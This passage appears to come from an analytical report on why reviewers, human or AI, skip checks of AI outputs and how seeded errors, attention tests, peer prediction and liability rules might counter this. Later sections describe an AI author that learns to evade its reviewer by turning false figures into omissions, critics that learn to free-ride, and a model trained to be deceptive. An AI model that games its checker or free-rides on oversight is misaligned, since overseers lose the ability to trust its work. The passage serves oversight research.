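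There is evidence that workload alone can weaken review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. *Flow-by-Flow* also reports that scientists who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. If submissions to a conference rose by half and its referees had no more time, each paper would get a third less attention even if no referee relied on anyone else.

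Even a diligent referee may also be unable to see some errors. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of AI-produced research in which auditors correctly judged whether a manuscript was flawed 53.7% of the time when they saw only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of how the AI had done the work. Adding referees who see only the manuscript would do little to catch such errors, though it ought to help catch invented references.

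### Code review after an AI has commented

When an AI reviewer comments on code before a colleague reads it, the colleague becomes a second inspector. The colleague can see the comments and has other work to do, and the AI may be highly reliable. Cymek and Manzey found the most loafing under these conditions.

We can't tell from OpenAI's results with its own AI reviewer whether people read code less carefully when an AI also reviews it. Fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but a good AI reviewer could cause that even if people were less careful.

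A company could find out by hiding the AI's comments on a random half of changes until the human reviewer has finished. Programmers would have to leave the code unchanged until then, because fixing the bugs the AI found would lower *q* in only one half. The company would then count the bugs that reviewers found and the AI missed, and compare the two halves. Comparing only review times would be misleading, since a reviewer who doesn't have to find the obvious bugs can finish sooner while checking just as carefully for the rest.

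If people found fewer bugs when they could see the AI's comments, they might be free-riding on the AI or overrating it. Telling them how often it misses bugs would help distinguish these explanations. That information should correct the mistaken belief, but a reviewer who bears little of the loss from a missed bug may still prefer to leave the work to the AI.

### Loafing and imitation among AI agents

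Experiments on AI agents can meet the standard more easily, because researchers can run the same model on the same task thousands of times and change only what it is told about its colleagues. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* comes close to doing this. But a model that goes along with a group may be treating the group's answer as evidence rather than leaving the work to others. The agents that built the sepsis program tested it less often in teams than a single agent did, but each team member also had an assigned part to work on, so the presence of colleagues was not the only difference.

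Besides free-riding, AI agents might skip checks because they imitate colleagues that skip them. To tell the two apart, a researcher could show a reviewing agent a colleague that has just checked an output thoroughly. An imitator would then check more carefully, and a free-rider would check less.

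## Ways to make a skipped check visible and costly

People who shared the job of monitoring an automated plant did not slack off if they expected individual feedback. Such feedback is hard to give when almost every output is right, because a careful reviewer and one who never looks will both approve nearly everything. Blockchain designers and economists have proposed ways to tell the two apart. Simpler remedies reduce the effort of checking or the reviewers' reliance on one another. The table lists each remedy with the premise of the verifier's dilemma that it addresses.

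| Remedy | Premise it answers | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | A check that finds nothing earns nothing | Experiments on AI outputs that measure checking; only theory and simulations for paying checkers this way |
| Attention tests | A skipped check looks like a real one | Mathematical models |
| Peer prediction | A skipped check looks like a real one | Experiments that train and score AI models; only theory for paying checkers |
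| One named checker | Another party's check protects me | Experiments on teams of AI agents |
| Fewer checkers | Another party's check protects me | Mathematical models |
| A record of who checked what | A skipped check looks like a real one | Related experiments on people |
| Cheaper checks | A check costs something | Use on AI-written code, and experiments on people |

### Planting errors for checkers to find

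When checks rarely find anything, one answer is to plant errors and reward whoever finds them. Teutsch and Reitwießner used this idea in Truebit, their design for a system in which Ethereum users pay strangers to run computations too large for the blockchain. They chose it over two simpler rules they had considered first. Paying for every check attracts people who take the money without looking, and paying only for bugs that occur naturally gives people no reason to check work they expect to be right.

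1. A customer posts a task, and the system picks a solver by lottery.
2. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and publishes a hash of each. A hash is a short code computed from the answer, which commits the solver to the answer without revealing it.
3. A random draw tells the solver which of the two to put forward. The draw combines the solver's own secret number with data from the next block, so nobody can predict it. It calls for the wrong answer about once in 1,000 tasks.
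4. Checkers work out the answer themselves and decide whether to challenge the solver, without knowing the result of the draw.
5. If somebody challenges a forced error, the solver reveals the secret number and the right answer. The challenger wins a jackpot, and the customer still gets a correct result.

The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that found nothing. If a check costs £5 and a forced error turns up once in 1,000 tasks, a lone challenger needs a jackpot of £5,000 to break even. But Teutsch and Reitwießner expect the solver, who knows about the forced error, to challenge it too. Two challengers get half the jackpot each, three get a quarter each, and four get an eighth each. A single checker who splits the jackpot with the solver therefore needs it to be £10,000.

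These shares shrink so fast that nobody gains by challenging under several names. The shrinking shares also limit the number of checkers. With a jackpot of £40,000, three checkers and the solver would get £5,000 each, and a fourth checker would bring everyone's share below the cost of the work.

An attacker who wants the system to accept a false answer could exploit the same rule by finding one forced error and challenging it a hundred times, leaving the honest checkers almost nothing. If they gave up, nobody would catch the false answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner advise checkers to choose tasks at random and to judge their likely income from the number of competitors, so that one bad payout does not drive them away. Truebit is also expensive. Its designers estimate that customers would pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation to fund the checking.

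Forced errors can be more frequent if the reward for finding one is smaller. Mamageishvili and Felten note that their rollup checker would check every claim if the system's designer posted false claims at a rate above *c* / (*R* + *L*), where *c* is the cost of a check, *R* is the reward for catching a false claim and *L* is the loss from missing one. If a check costs £1 and *R* and *L* are both £50, the designer would need to make just over 1% of claims false.

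### A bonus that does not depend on the AI's error rate

Yin, Su and Li apply the idea to people who review AI outputs. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share *ρ* of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus *b* for correcting each of these answers. The reviewer knows *ρ* and *b* but not which tasks are affected.

Let *e* be the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1, and suppose it is also the chance of finding an error that is there. In the paper's simplest example, the cost rises with the square of the effort, so each improvement is harder than the last. If full effort on the market report costs £50, the reviewer's average gain per report is

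*ρbe* − 50*e*²

A little more effort adds to the bonus at the rate *ρb* and to the cost at the rate 100*e*. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, at

*e* = *ρb* / 100

The AI's own error rate does not appear in this formula. If the company seeds 5% of reports and pays £1,600 for each seed found, *ρb* is £80 and the analyst's effort is 0.8. The analyst then catches 80% of errors, real or seeded, and earns an average of £64 per report for effort that costs them £32. The table compares this with a bonus that is paid for every correct report and set to produce the same effort.

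| Reports that are wrong (*q*) | Average pay per report, bonus for accuracy | Average pay per report, bonus for seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £784 | £64 |
| 1% | £7,984 | £64 |
| 0.1% | £79,984 | £64 |

A wrong report costs the company £20,000, so catching 80% of errors saves it £160 per report when 1% of reports are wrong. Leaving aside the cost of making seeds, the scheme pays for itself until the error rate falls to 0.4%. With a bonus for accuracy, the company would stop paying for checks when the error rate fell to about 7%.

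Only the product of *ρ* and *b* matters in this model, but in practice their individual values matter too. At Truebit's rate of one in 1,000, a weekly report would contain a seed about once in 19 years, and the bonus would have to be £80,000. Rare seeds suit reviewers who handle thousands of items.

Yin, Su and Li tested the scheme in simulations based on a survey of American voters and a dataset on proteins. An employer with a fixed budget bought human corrections to an AI's predictions to estimate a figure, such as the share of people who approved of a candidate's messages after the 2020 election. The scheme cost about 80% less than the other methods on the survey and 70% less on the proteins for the same precision. The simulated reviewers chose their effort by the formula, so these savings depend on real people doing the same. The scheme still did better than the other methods when the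 simulated reviewers valued the bonus at 25% to 75% of what the employer had assumed.

Researchers have also planted errors to measure how well people check AI outputs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) put errors into the plans an AI tool made before drafting a text, to see whether users relied on the tool too much or too little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists another experiment, in which researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's quiz answers, summaries and trip plans. A company could start with measurements like these and decide later whether to tie pay to the results.

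### How seeding can fail

Reviewers must not be able to tell seeds from ordinary outputs. If the analyst thinks a report has a 4% chance of containing a seed rather than 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.8 to 0.64. An analyst who recognises every seed will correct those and ignore everything else. The company then catches no real errors and pays an average of £80 per report, even though its records show that the analyst caught every seed.

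Yin, Su and Li suggest two ways to make seeds hard to recognise. The employer can reuse the AI's real mistakes that somebody has since corrected, but this requires a stock of them. It can also alter correct outputs, which is easier to do in bulk but may produce errors that look artificial. With figures, a small change may pass as an acceptable answer and a large one may be obvious. It matters less if a seed is easy to correct, as long as finding it takes as much work as finding a real error.

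A reviewer with access to a similar AI can also spot seeds by running the task again. The new answer will often differ from the altered one, which exposes the seed without the reviewer checking the sources. This method misses a real error if the AI repeats it.

Seeds can also do harm if they reach users. In the example, 5% of reports contain a seed and the analyst misses a fifth of those, so 1% of all reports would go out with a planted error if nobody removed the seeds. That is about five times the share that would go out with a real error. Truebit avoids this problem because the solver has committed to a correct answer in advance. The company would have to keep a clean copy of each seeded report and hold the report until the review was over. Seeds also take up careful checkers' time, as the invalid blocks in the simulated Ethereum did.

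A seed can be a valid item as well as an error. Zhao and colleagues use "flag" to mean any planted object, valid or not, that a checker can find and report. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* uses a "capture-the-flag" protocol to keep the checkers of AI training from being lazy. In the market-report example, the company could put a random code beside each table in its internal copies of the sources and ask the analyst to note the codes. Users would never see the codes, but noting them would prove only that the analyst had opened the right page.

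The hardest problem is making seeds that resemble real faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI review set-ups on them. AI models found the first batch of errors too easily for it to be a useful test, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. The best system found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions.

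A reviewer's score therefore depends heavily on the choice of seeds. Litvak does not know how closely the seeds resemble real errors, or how common each kind of error is in real papers. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of altered figures and 30% of omissions. If all the seeds are altered figures, the reviewer scores 90%, but catches only 60% of real errors if those are split evenly between the two kinds. A bonus could widen this gap if reviewers learn to look for the kinds of error the company tends to plant.

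A bonus for finding planted errors can also encourage reviewers to flag everything. Litvak's more successful systems generally made more comments, as many as 704 on the ten papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. In Truebit, a checker who challenges a correct answer loses a deposit. Yin, Su and Li's scheme pays only for the right answer, so a vague warning earns nothing.

### Asking for proof of attention

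In an attention test, checkers are asked at unpredictable times for something they would know only if they had done the work. Mamageishvili and Felten calculate how often checkers must be asked. Let *P* be the chance of being asked, *p* the payment for a right answer and *f* the cost of answering. *L* is now the deposit that a checker loses by failing to answer. The checker must decide whether to check before knowing whether it will be asked.

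A checker who does the work gains *P*(*p* − *f*) − *c* on average, and one who skips it loses *PL*. Checking is the better choice when

*P*(*p* − *f*) − *c* > −*PL*, which gives *P* > *c* / (*p* − *f* + *L*)

The share of false claims does not appear here either, so checkers have a reason to keep checking even if nobody ever cheats. Suppose checking and answering cost £1 each, the payment is £51 and the deposit is £50. Checkers are then better off checking if the chance of a question is above 1%.

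At 1%, though, a checker earns back only 50p of the £1 that each check costs, and would do better to quit. A large deposit makes skipping risky but doesn't cover this loss. To keep checkers in the system, *P*(*p* − *f*) must cover the cost of the check, which raises the required chance to 2%. It must also make up for whatever the deposit could have earned elsewhere.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's design, the party that posts a claim keeps the result hidden at first and publishes a random challenge. Each checker computes the result and hashes it with the challenge and a secret key. If the hash is below a threshold, the checker must respond. A checker who has not computed the result cannot tell whether to respond, and a wrong guess costs the deposit. Copying another checker's response does not help, because each checker has a different key.

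*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes a test that would fit into existing rollups. Whoever posts a result publishes a single hash representing the rollup's whole state. A program on the main blockchain randomly determines whether to hold a test and which checker to test. That checker must supply the two hashes from which the posted one was made by a deadline or pay a penalty. A checker who has processed the transactions already has both hashes.

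Lee estimates that running a checker costs at most about $600 a month, or 14 cents per ten-minute round. With ten checkers and a penalty of about $500, a test in 0.28% of rounds is enough to make checking worthwhile. That is one test every two and a half days, or one per checker every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days per checker, which fits a monthly cost of $200 instead.) A hundred checkers would need ten times as many tests, because each checker would be a tenth as likely to face a given test.

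Passing either test proves only that a checker has the result, not that the checker computed it. A lazy checker could get the result from a colleague who did the work. Lee adds that a checker who passes may still be unable to make a valid challenge, citing a misconfigured virtual machine on the Kroma rollup in 2024.

Successful attention tests make everyone check, but most groups don't need that many checkers. Naming one reviewer and testing only that person is cheaper. Suppose the company names one analyst for the market report, asks for proof on one report in ten, and takes no deposit. If answering costs £5, the company must pay £505 each time it asks for proof, an average of £50.50 per report. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus for accuracy would cost £5,000 per correct report.

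A report has no hidden hash to ask for, so the company would need a substitute. After the analyst approves the report, it could ask where three randomly chosen figures came from. The time limit would have to be too short for someone who had not already checked the figures. Marking the three figures in advance would not work, because the analyst could check those and skip the rest. For code, the company could choose an input at random and ask what the program returns or what value a variable has halfway through.

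These questions would show that the reviewer had opened the sources or run the program, but not that the reviewer had thought about either. An AI assistant could answer many of them for the reviewer. Mamageishvili, Felten and Lee used mathematical models, so how real reviewers would respond to such tests remains an open question.

### Comparing checkers with one another

Peer prediction can be used when nobody has the right answers or the parties trust nobody to keep them. It pays checkers according to how their reports compare with other checkers' reports. Zhao and colleagues combine it with flags. Each checker reports that an item is valid, contains a flag or is dishonest. The system compares the report with another checker's and looks up the payment in a table of scores. With more than two checkers, it averages the scores from comparisons with all the others.

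Zhao and colleagues choose the scores so that honest checking covers its cost and guessing or misreporting loses money. They prove that such scores exist for two checkers under mild conditions, and that the method extends to larger groups.

A simplified example shows why the flags are necessary. Suppose nobody cheats, 10% of items contain a flag, and a check costs £1 and always finds the flag. Each checker earns £2 when two reports match and loses £20 when they differ.

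| What the checker does | Average result if the other checks honestly | Average result if the other always reports "valid" without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | Gains £1.00 | Loses £1.20 |
| Reports "valid" without looking | Loses £0.20 | Gains £2.00 |

If the other checker is honest, a checker does better by being honest too. Without flags, every honest report would be "valid", and a checker who never looked would earn £2 each time, £1 more than an honest one.

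The last column shows that if both checkers expect each other to skip the work, both earn more by reporting "valid" without looking than by being honest. Zhao and colleagues' guarantees apply when the other checkers are honest, apart from a limited number who collude or misbehave. The scheme is therefore better at keeping an honest group honest than at getting a group that has stopped checking to start again.

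Shared mistakes are another danger. Zhao and colleagues assume that, given the truth about an item, what one checker sees is independent of what another sees. This is often false of AI reviewers, since even models from different developers tend to make the same errors. Suppose nine of ten reviewers use the same AI tool, which misses a wrong figure, and all nine report "valid". The tenth, who traced the figure to its source, disagrees and loses £20 under the scores in the example. After a few such losses, that reviewer may learn to report whatever the tool would.

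A company that plants its own flags knows where they are, so it can pay for each one found. Peer prediction is more useful to a group of organisations that rely on the same AI model and don't trust any one member to hold the answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score the answers of language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after seeing another's. The score for the answer it has seen is

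log(probability after) − log(probability before)

If the expert's estimate rises from 20% to 60%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. So an answer scores well if it helps predict what others will answer.

Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it on these scores. The model recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

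This is good evidence that comparing answers can expose deception by a much stronger model. But the experiments neither paid anyone to check nor measured checkers' effort. The scores also reward models for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong. If several models share a false belief, each one's answer predicts the others' very well.

### Plainer remedies

A checker who is named as the one responsible can't count on somebody else to do the work. This remedy has also been tested the most directly on AI agents. In the sepsis experiment, naming a safety lead worked better than making every agent responsible, especially alongside a written specification.

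A named person can still skip the check undetected, and may lose too little from an error to care. Seeded errors and attention tests address both problems, and they take less work when only one person needs them.

The game models favour using fewer checkers because each added checker gives the others more reason to skip. Truebit's shrinking jackpot shares apply the same idea. But in the experiments on pairs of people, the second person usually added something. An organisation could reasonably keep a second reviewer who works independently, but has less reason to add a tenth.

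Publishing who checked what makes it easier to expose a false claim to have checked something. Nobody can disprove a tick in a box marked "reviewed", but if a reviewer writes that the revenue figure matches page 41 of the company's filing, a colleague can open page 41 and compare. The other nine teams could then safely skip that figure, as long as somebody re-checks a few entries at random. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on plant monitoring and volunteering, where people tended to do more if their own contribution would be known, but those experiments didn't involve AI outputs.

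Faster checks weaken the dilemma by reducing the time a reviewer saves by skipping them. The effect could be sudden for a reviewer like Lijo's AI model, which usually checked either everything or nothing. If a faster tool cut a full check from 27 minutes to nine, the break-even error rate would fall from 4.5% to 1.5%. A full check would then be worthwhile at an error rate of 2%, where the model had usually checked nothing. This is a prediction, because Lijo varied the error rate but not the time a look-up takes.

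*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists experiments on giving people disclaimers, highlighting and descriptions of the AI's typical failures. Aids that show reviewers where to look save time on every output, but reviewers who rely on them may stop checking the rest.

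## How miners differ from human and automated auditors

The verifier's dilemma and several of these remedies come from blockchain research. How well the remedies apply to AI outputs depends on how closely a miner's position resembles that of a person or an AI model reviewing a report.

| | Miner validating a block | Person reviewing AI output | AI model reviewing AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from skipping a check** | A head start on the next block | Time for other work | None for the model, but its operator saves computing costs |
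| **Cost of missing an error** | The reward for its own block, usually within minutes | Often a small part of the loss, months later or never | None for the model, but its operator or users may lose |
| **Source of errors** | Mostly faulty software, though attacks are possible | Mostly accidents | Accidents, unless the author has adapted to the checker |
| **Definite right answer** | Yes | For some figures and citations | For some figures and citations |
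| **Named and liable** | Often known by name, but with no general legal duty to validate | Usually named and sometimes liable | Not liable itself, though its operator may be |
| **Who decides the effort** | The miner | The reviewer, within the time the employer allows | Whoever sets its instructions and budget |

### How soon a missed error hurts

Miners and people gain something similar from skipping a check, because both save time immediately. The consequences of missing an error differ much more. A miner that builds on an invalid block loses its reward when the rest of the network extends the valid chain, which normally takes minutes. Even the first fork of July 2015 ended within two hours. Nobody had to complain, investigate or sue, and the miners that had skipped validation bore the loss themselves.

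A wrong figure in the market report may contribute to a decision that goes badly a year later. By then the analyst who approved the figure may have left, and the company may blame the outcome on something else. The analyst never learns that the check was worth doing, whereas a miner that loses a block has a reason to change its software.

Errors can survive for years even when professional auditors are looking for them. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) describes what happened at Wirecard, a German financial technology company. Journalists at the Financial Times questioned its accounts in April 2015. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that its auditor, Ernst & Young, had refused to approve them, for the first time in ten years. The company filed for bankruptcy a week later, after allegations of a €3.2 billion fraud. An accidental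 error in an AI report is easier to find in that nobody is hiding it, but there may be no journalists looking for it.

### Whether anyone can prove the error

Anyone who re-runs a block's transactions under the same rules should get the same answer, so a miner can't argue that an invalid block was good enough. Checking a revenue figure in a report can be just as clear-cut. But careful readers may disagree about whether the report left out an important risk, so a reviewer who never read it can claim to have judged the omission unimportant.

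This makes it harder to deter skipping with a penalty. In Bauer's model of firms that promise to pay for missed AI errors, the expected cost of the promise is proportional to the chance that somebody can trace the failure to the firm and prove it. The outside evaluator whose clients traced one missed error in twenty needed £100,000 at stake before checking was worthwhile. If the clients could prove only half of the errors they traced, the evaluator would need £200,000 at stake.

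Failures that nobody can prove also make a firm's record look better than it is. Suppose a firm catches 60 of 100 AI errors, and clients can prove 20 of the 40 it misses. Its recorded catch rate is then 60 out of 80, or 75%, instead of 60%. Bauer shows how to correct for this, but the correction requires estimating how many failures go unproved.

It is easier to prove that a court citation was invented, because a case either exists or it doesn't. The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had made up. According to Vaquill AI (2026), it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database contains only errors that somebody caught, so we can't tell from it how often lawyers skip the check.

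### What duties and liability add

Lawyers are a good test of the premise that nothing else maintains the level of checking, since they have professional duties and sign what they file. In May 2025, an order from the US District Court for the Central District of California described a brief that two law firms prepared together. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline, which contained false legal research, and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put the material into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. Each firm may have relied on the other to check them, or the lawyers at K&L Gates may have trusted a colleague's research without thinking about who had checked it.

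The ABA Journal reports that the firms were jointly and severally liable for the penalty, so either could have had to pay all of it. That discourages each firm from counting on the other to bear half the loss. But Michael Wilner, the retired judge who decided the matter, called it a "collective debacle" and did not penalise any individual lawyer. Any loss to the people who could have checked the citations therefore came from their firms or from damage to their reputations.

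Litigation also has an opponent who benefits from finding mistakes, a checker that most AI outputs lack. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations. Such payments cover time spent contesting the filing, so they are not quite a bounty, and opponents still earn nothing from a check that finds no mistakes. Some opponents don't check. The ABA Journal quotes a Minneapolis court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations, though it did not penalise the lawyer, who had cited no false cases himself.

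Research on financial auditors provides better evidence of how liability affects effort. *Litigation Risk and Key Audit Matter Disclosures* (2025) found that auditors in China charged more and worked longer hours after a new securities law increased their sense of risk. The hours are a better measure of effort, because a higher fee may only compensate for the risk of being sued.

Liability can also affect audits through the client who pays for them. Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* describes how Hyun Jong Park and colleagues studied US states that dropped a rule limiting when auditors could blame a client's own negligence. Clients then faced more legal risk relative to their auditors. They paid higher audit fees and had to correct their published accounts less often. Corrections may have fallen because clients bought better audits,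 or because clients facing more legal risk were slower to admit mistakes.

More liability doesn't always produce more effort. Bigus and Georgiou model judges who know that a scandal happened and therefore underestimate how much work the auditor did. Suppose investors would lose £100,000 on average without an audit, and an auditor who spends £*x* thousand divides this loss by 1 + *x*. The efficient amount to spend is £9,000, which reduces the expected loss to £10,000. Suppose the law also treats £9,000 as adequate care.

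If judges underestimate the auditor's work by £5,000, the auditor has to spend £14,000 to be safe from damages, which is more than the extra work is worth. If they underestimate it by £12,000, being safe would cost £21,000, so the auditor does better to spend £9,000 and expect to pay £10,000 in damages. Capping damages at a quarter of the loss would reduce the auditor's spending to £4,000 in both cases.

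Auditors also face inspections of their work, which don't depend on an error coming to light. The law firm Stites & Harbison reports that inspectors from the US audit regulator found too little evidence behind the auditor's opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the regulator deliberately reviews many audits that look risky. An opinion can also be right despite thin evidence. Even so, naming the auditors and making them liable was not enough to ensure adequate work.

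The premise that nothing else sustains checking is therefore false for many professionals, but the dilemma remains. Liability increases *L* for the person who has to check, but checking still depends on whether the expected penalty outweighs the effort. A duty that nobody enforces doesn't change *L*, except for people who would feel bad about neglecting it.

### Two auditors who sign one report

Joint audits resemble the market-report example more closely than ordinary audits do. In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company's accounts and sign a single report, so each can save money by leaving work to the other. France has required joint audits of public companies since 1966. Denmark dropped a similar requirement in 2005, and by 2009 only 19 of 182 Danish companies had more than one auditor.

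*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng et al., 2014) models this temptation. In the model, a big audit firm can gather evidence more cheaply than a small one and bears more of the loss from a missed error. In a simplified example that gives the same pattern as the paper's results, each unit of evidence reduces the auditors' total expected loss by £100. A big firm pays £1 for its first unit, £2 for its second and so on, while a small firm's costs rise twice as fast. Each firm gathers evidence until the next unit costs more than it saves that firm.

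| Auditors | Share of the loss | Units of evidence | Approximate cost of gathering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 100% | 100 | £5,000 |
| Two big firms | 50% each | 50 + 50 = 100 | £2,500 |
| One big and one small firm | 70% and 30% | 70 + 15 = 85 | £2,700 |

Two big firms working together gather as much evidence as one, at a lower cost because neither has to do the most expensive work. A big firm and a small one gather less, because the big firm no longer bears the whole loss and the small firm doesn't make up the difference. Dividing responsibility therefore does the most harm when it is shared with someone worse at checking. A company that made its best analyst share responsibility for the loss with a junior colleague could end up with less checking.

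Actual joint audits look better than this. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) compared a large sample of European companies and found that French joint audits had higher fees and lower audit risk. They interpret the fees as payment for extra effort, but some of the extra cost may come from coordinating two firms, and France may differ from other countries in ways that also affect audits. Deng and colleagues describe the findings of earlier studies as mixed. Still, the French result fits the experiments on pairs of people, in which the second person usually added something.

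### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July moved the deadline for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

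The amendments did not change the wording of the duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Article 14 does not specify how many outputs they must check or how long they should spend on each, so a reviewer could have all the required tools and still approve every output without reading it.

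The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using one may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" should rule out primed checks like those in hospitals, but it doesn't prevent either person from assuming the other will catch a mistake. Police, migration, border control and asylum work is exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

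Regulation 2026/1744 also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that staff working with AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. This could matter to reviewers who would check more if they understood how often the AI is wrong. An ordinary market report would probably not count as a high-risk use, so Article 14 would give the ten teams little help even once it applies.

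### Whose interests an AI reviewer serves

An AI reviewer gains no free time by skipping a check. It skips checks to save effort only if its training or instructions lead it to, as when Lijo's reviewer followed the costs stated in its prompt. Whoever pays for the computing gains from a skipped check, and that party's interests determine whether the verifier's dilemma applies.

Suppose an AI can check the market report for £5. A company that runs one reviewer for all ten teams checks every report, because £5 is less than the average loss of £200. Nobody has a reason to free-ride, because one budget-holder bears both the cost and the whole loss.

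Now suppose ten separate companies buy the report, and each decides whether to run its own AI reviewer and would tell the others about any error it found. Each weighs the £5 cost of a check against an average loss of £20 if nobody checks. This is the same volunteer's dilemma as before, with a 21% chance that nobody runs a check. The companies have an interest in free-riding even though their AI reviewers don't.

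A firm that sells AI reviews has the same reason to skimp as any other outside evaluator. If it charges £10 for a review, it makes £5 on a thorough one that uses £5 of computing and £9.50 on a quick one that uses 50p. Customers could ask for logs of the computing used, which are easier to inspect than a person's attention, although a long review isn't necessarily a good one.

Training can also produce free-riding among AI reviewers run by one operator. Agarwal and colleagues expect this problem when several critics examine the same answer. Suppose the operator gives every critic a reward of 100 whenever any of them catches a bad answer, and subtracts 1 from a critic's reward for each check it makes. If 2% of answers are bad and the other critics already catch 90% of those, an additional critic that catches every bad answer gains an average of 0.2 per check and loses 1. Training would make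 it check less, although it would make a net gain of 1 per check if it were the only critic. Agarwal and colleagues suggest rewarding only complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, but acknowledge that these may be hard to identify.

For AI reviewers, the premise that nothing else sustains checking is true only if the operator allows it, because the operator can instruct the reviewer to check everything and pay for the computing. But *Flow-by-Flow* argues that AI can't relieve an accountable person of the duty to review, because a reviewer that makes mistakes needs checking too. Someone who approves an output by relying on an unverified AI reviewer certifies something that nobody has reviewed. A company that has measured how many seeded errors its AI reviewer misses has better grounds for relying on it.

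### When an AI author adapts to its checker

In the game models, a cheat takes advantage when checking falls, while accidental errors stay as common as before. An AI author's errors can become more common too, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If its developer trains it on a reviewer's verdicts, the training rewards whatever the reviewer approves, including errors the reviewer misses, and so makes those errors more likely.

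When checking stops, an author that adapts in this way makes more errors, which gives checkers a reason to resume, just as a cheat does. But the checkers have to notice the change, and adaptation can hide it. Suppose ten in 1,000 market reports are wrong, eight because of a false figure and two because they leave out something important. The AI reviewer traces every figure but never looks for omissions. Training might teach the author to leave out any figure it can't find, which would replace the eight false figures with eight omissions. The reviewer would then find nothing wrong, although ten reports would still be misleading.

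This doesn't happen while the author's training is fixed and the author never sees the reviewer's verdicts. Its errors are then accidental, as they are in the models. The next round of training can change that. It can also change if the author reads the reviewer's comments and revises its draft until the reviewer stops objecting, because the author may remove a claim instead of correcting it. A company could detect such a shift by having someone check a sample of reports for omissions and keeping the results away from the author and out of its training.
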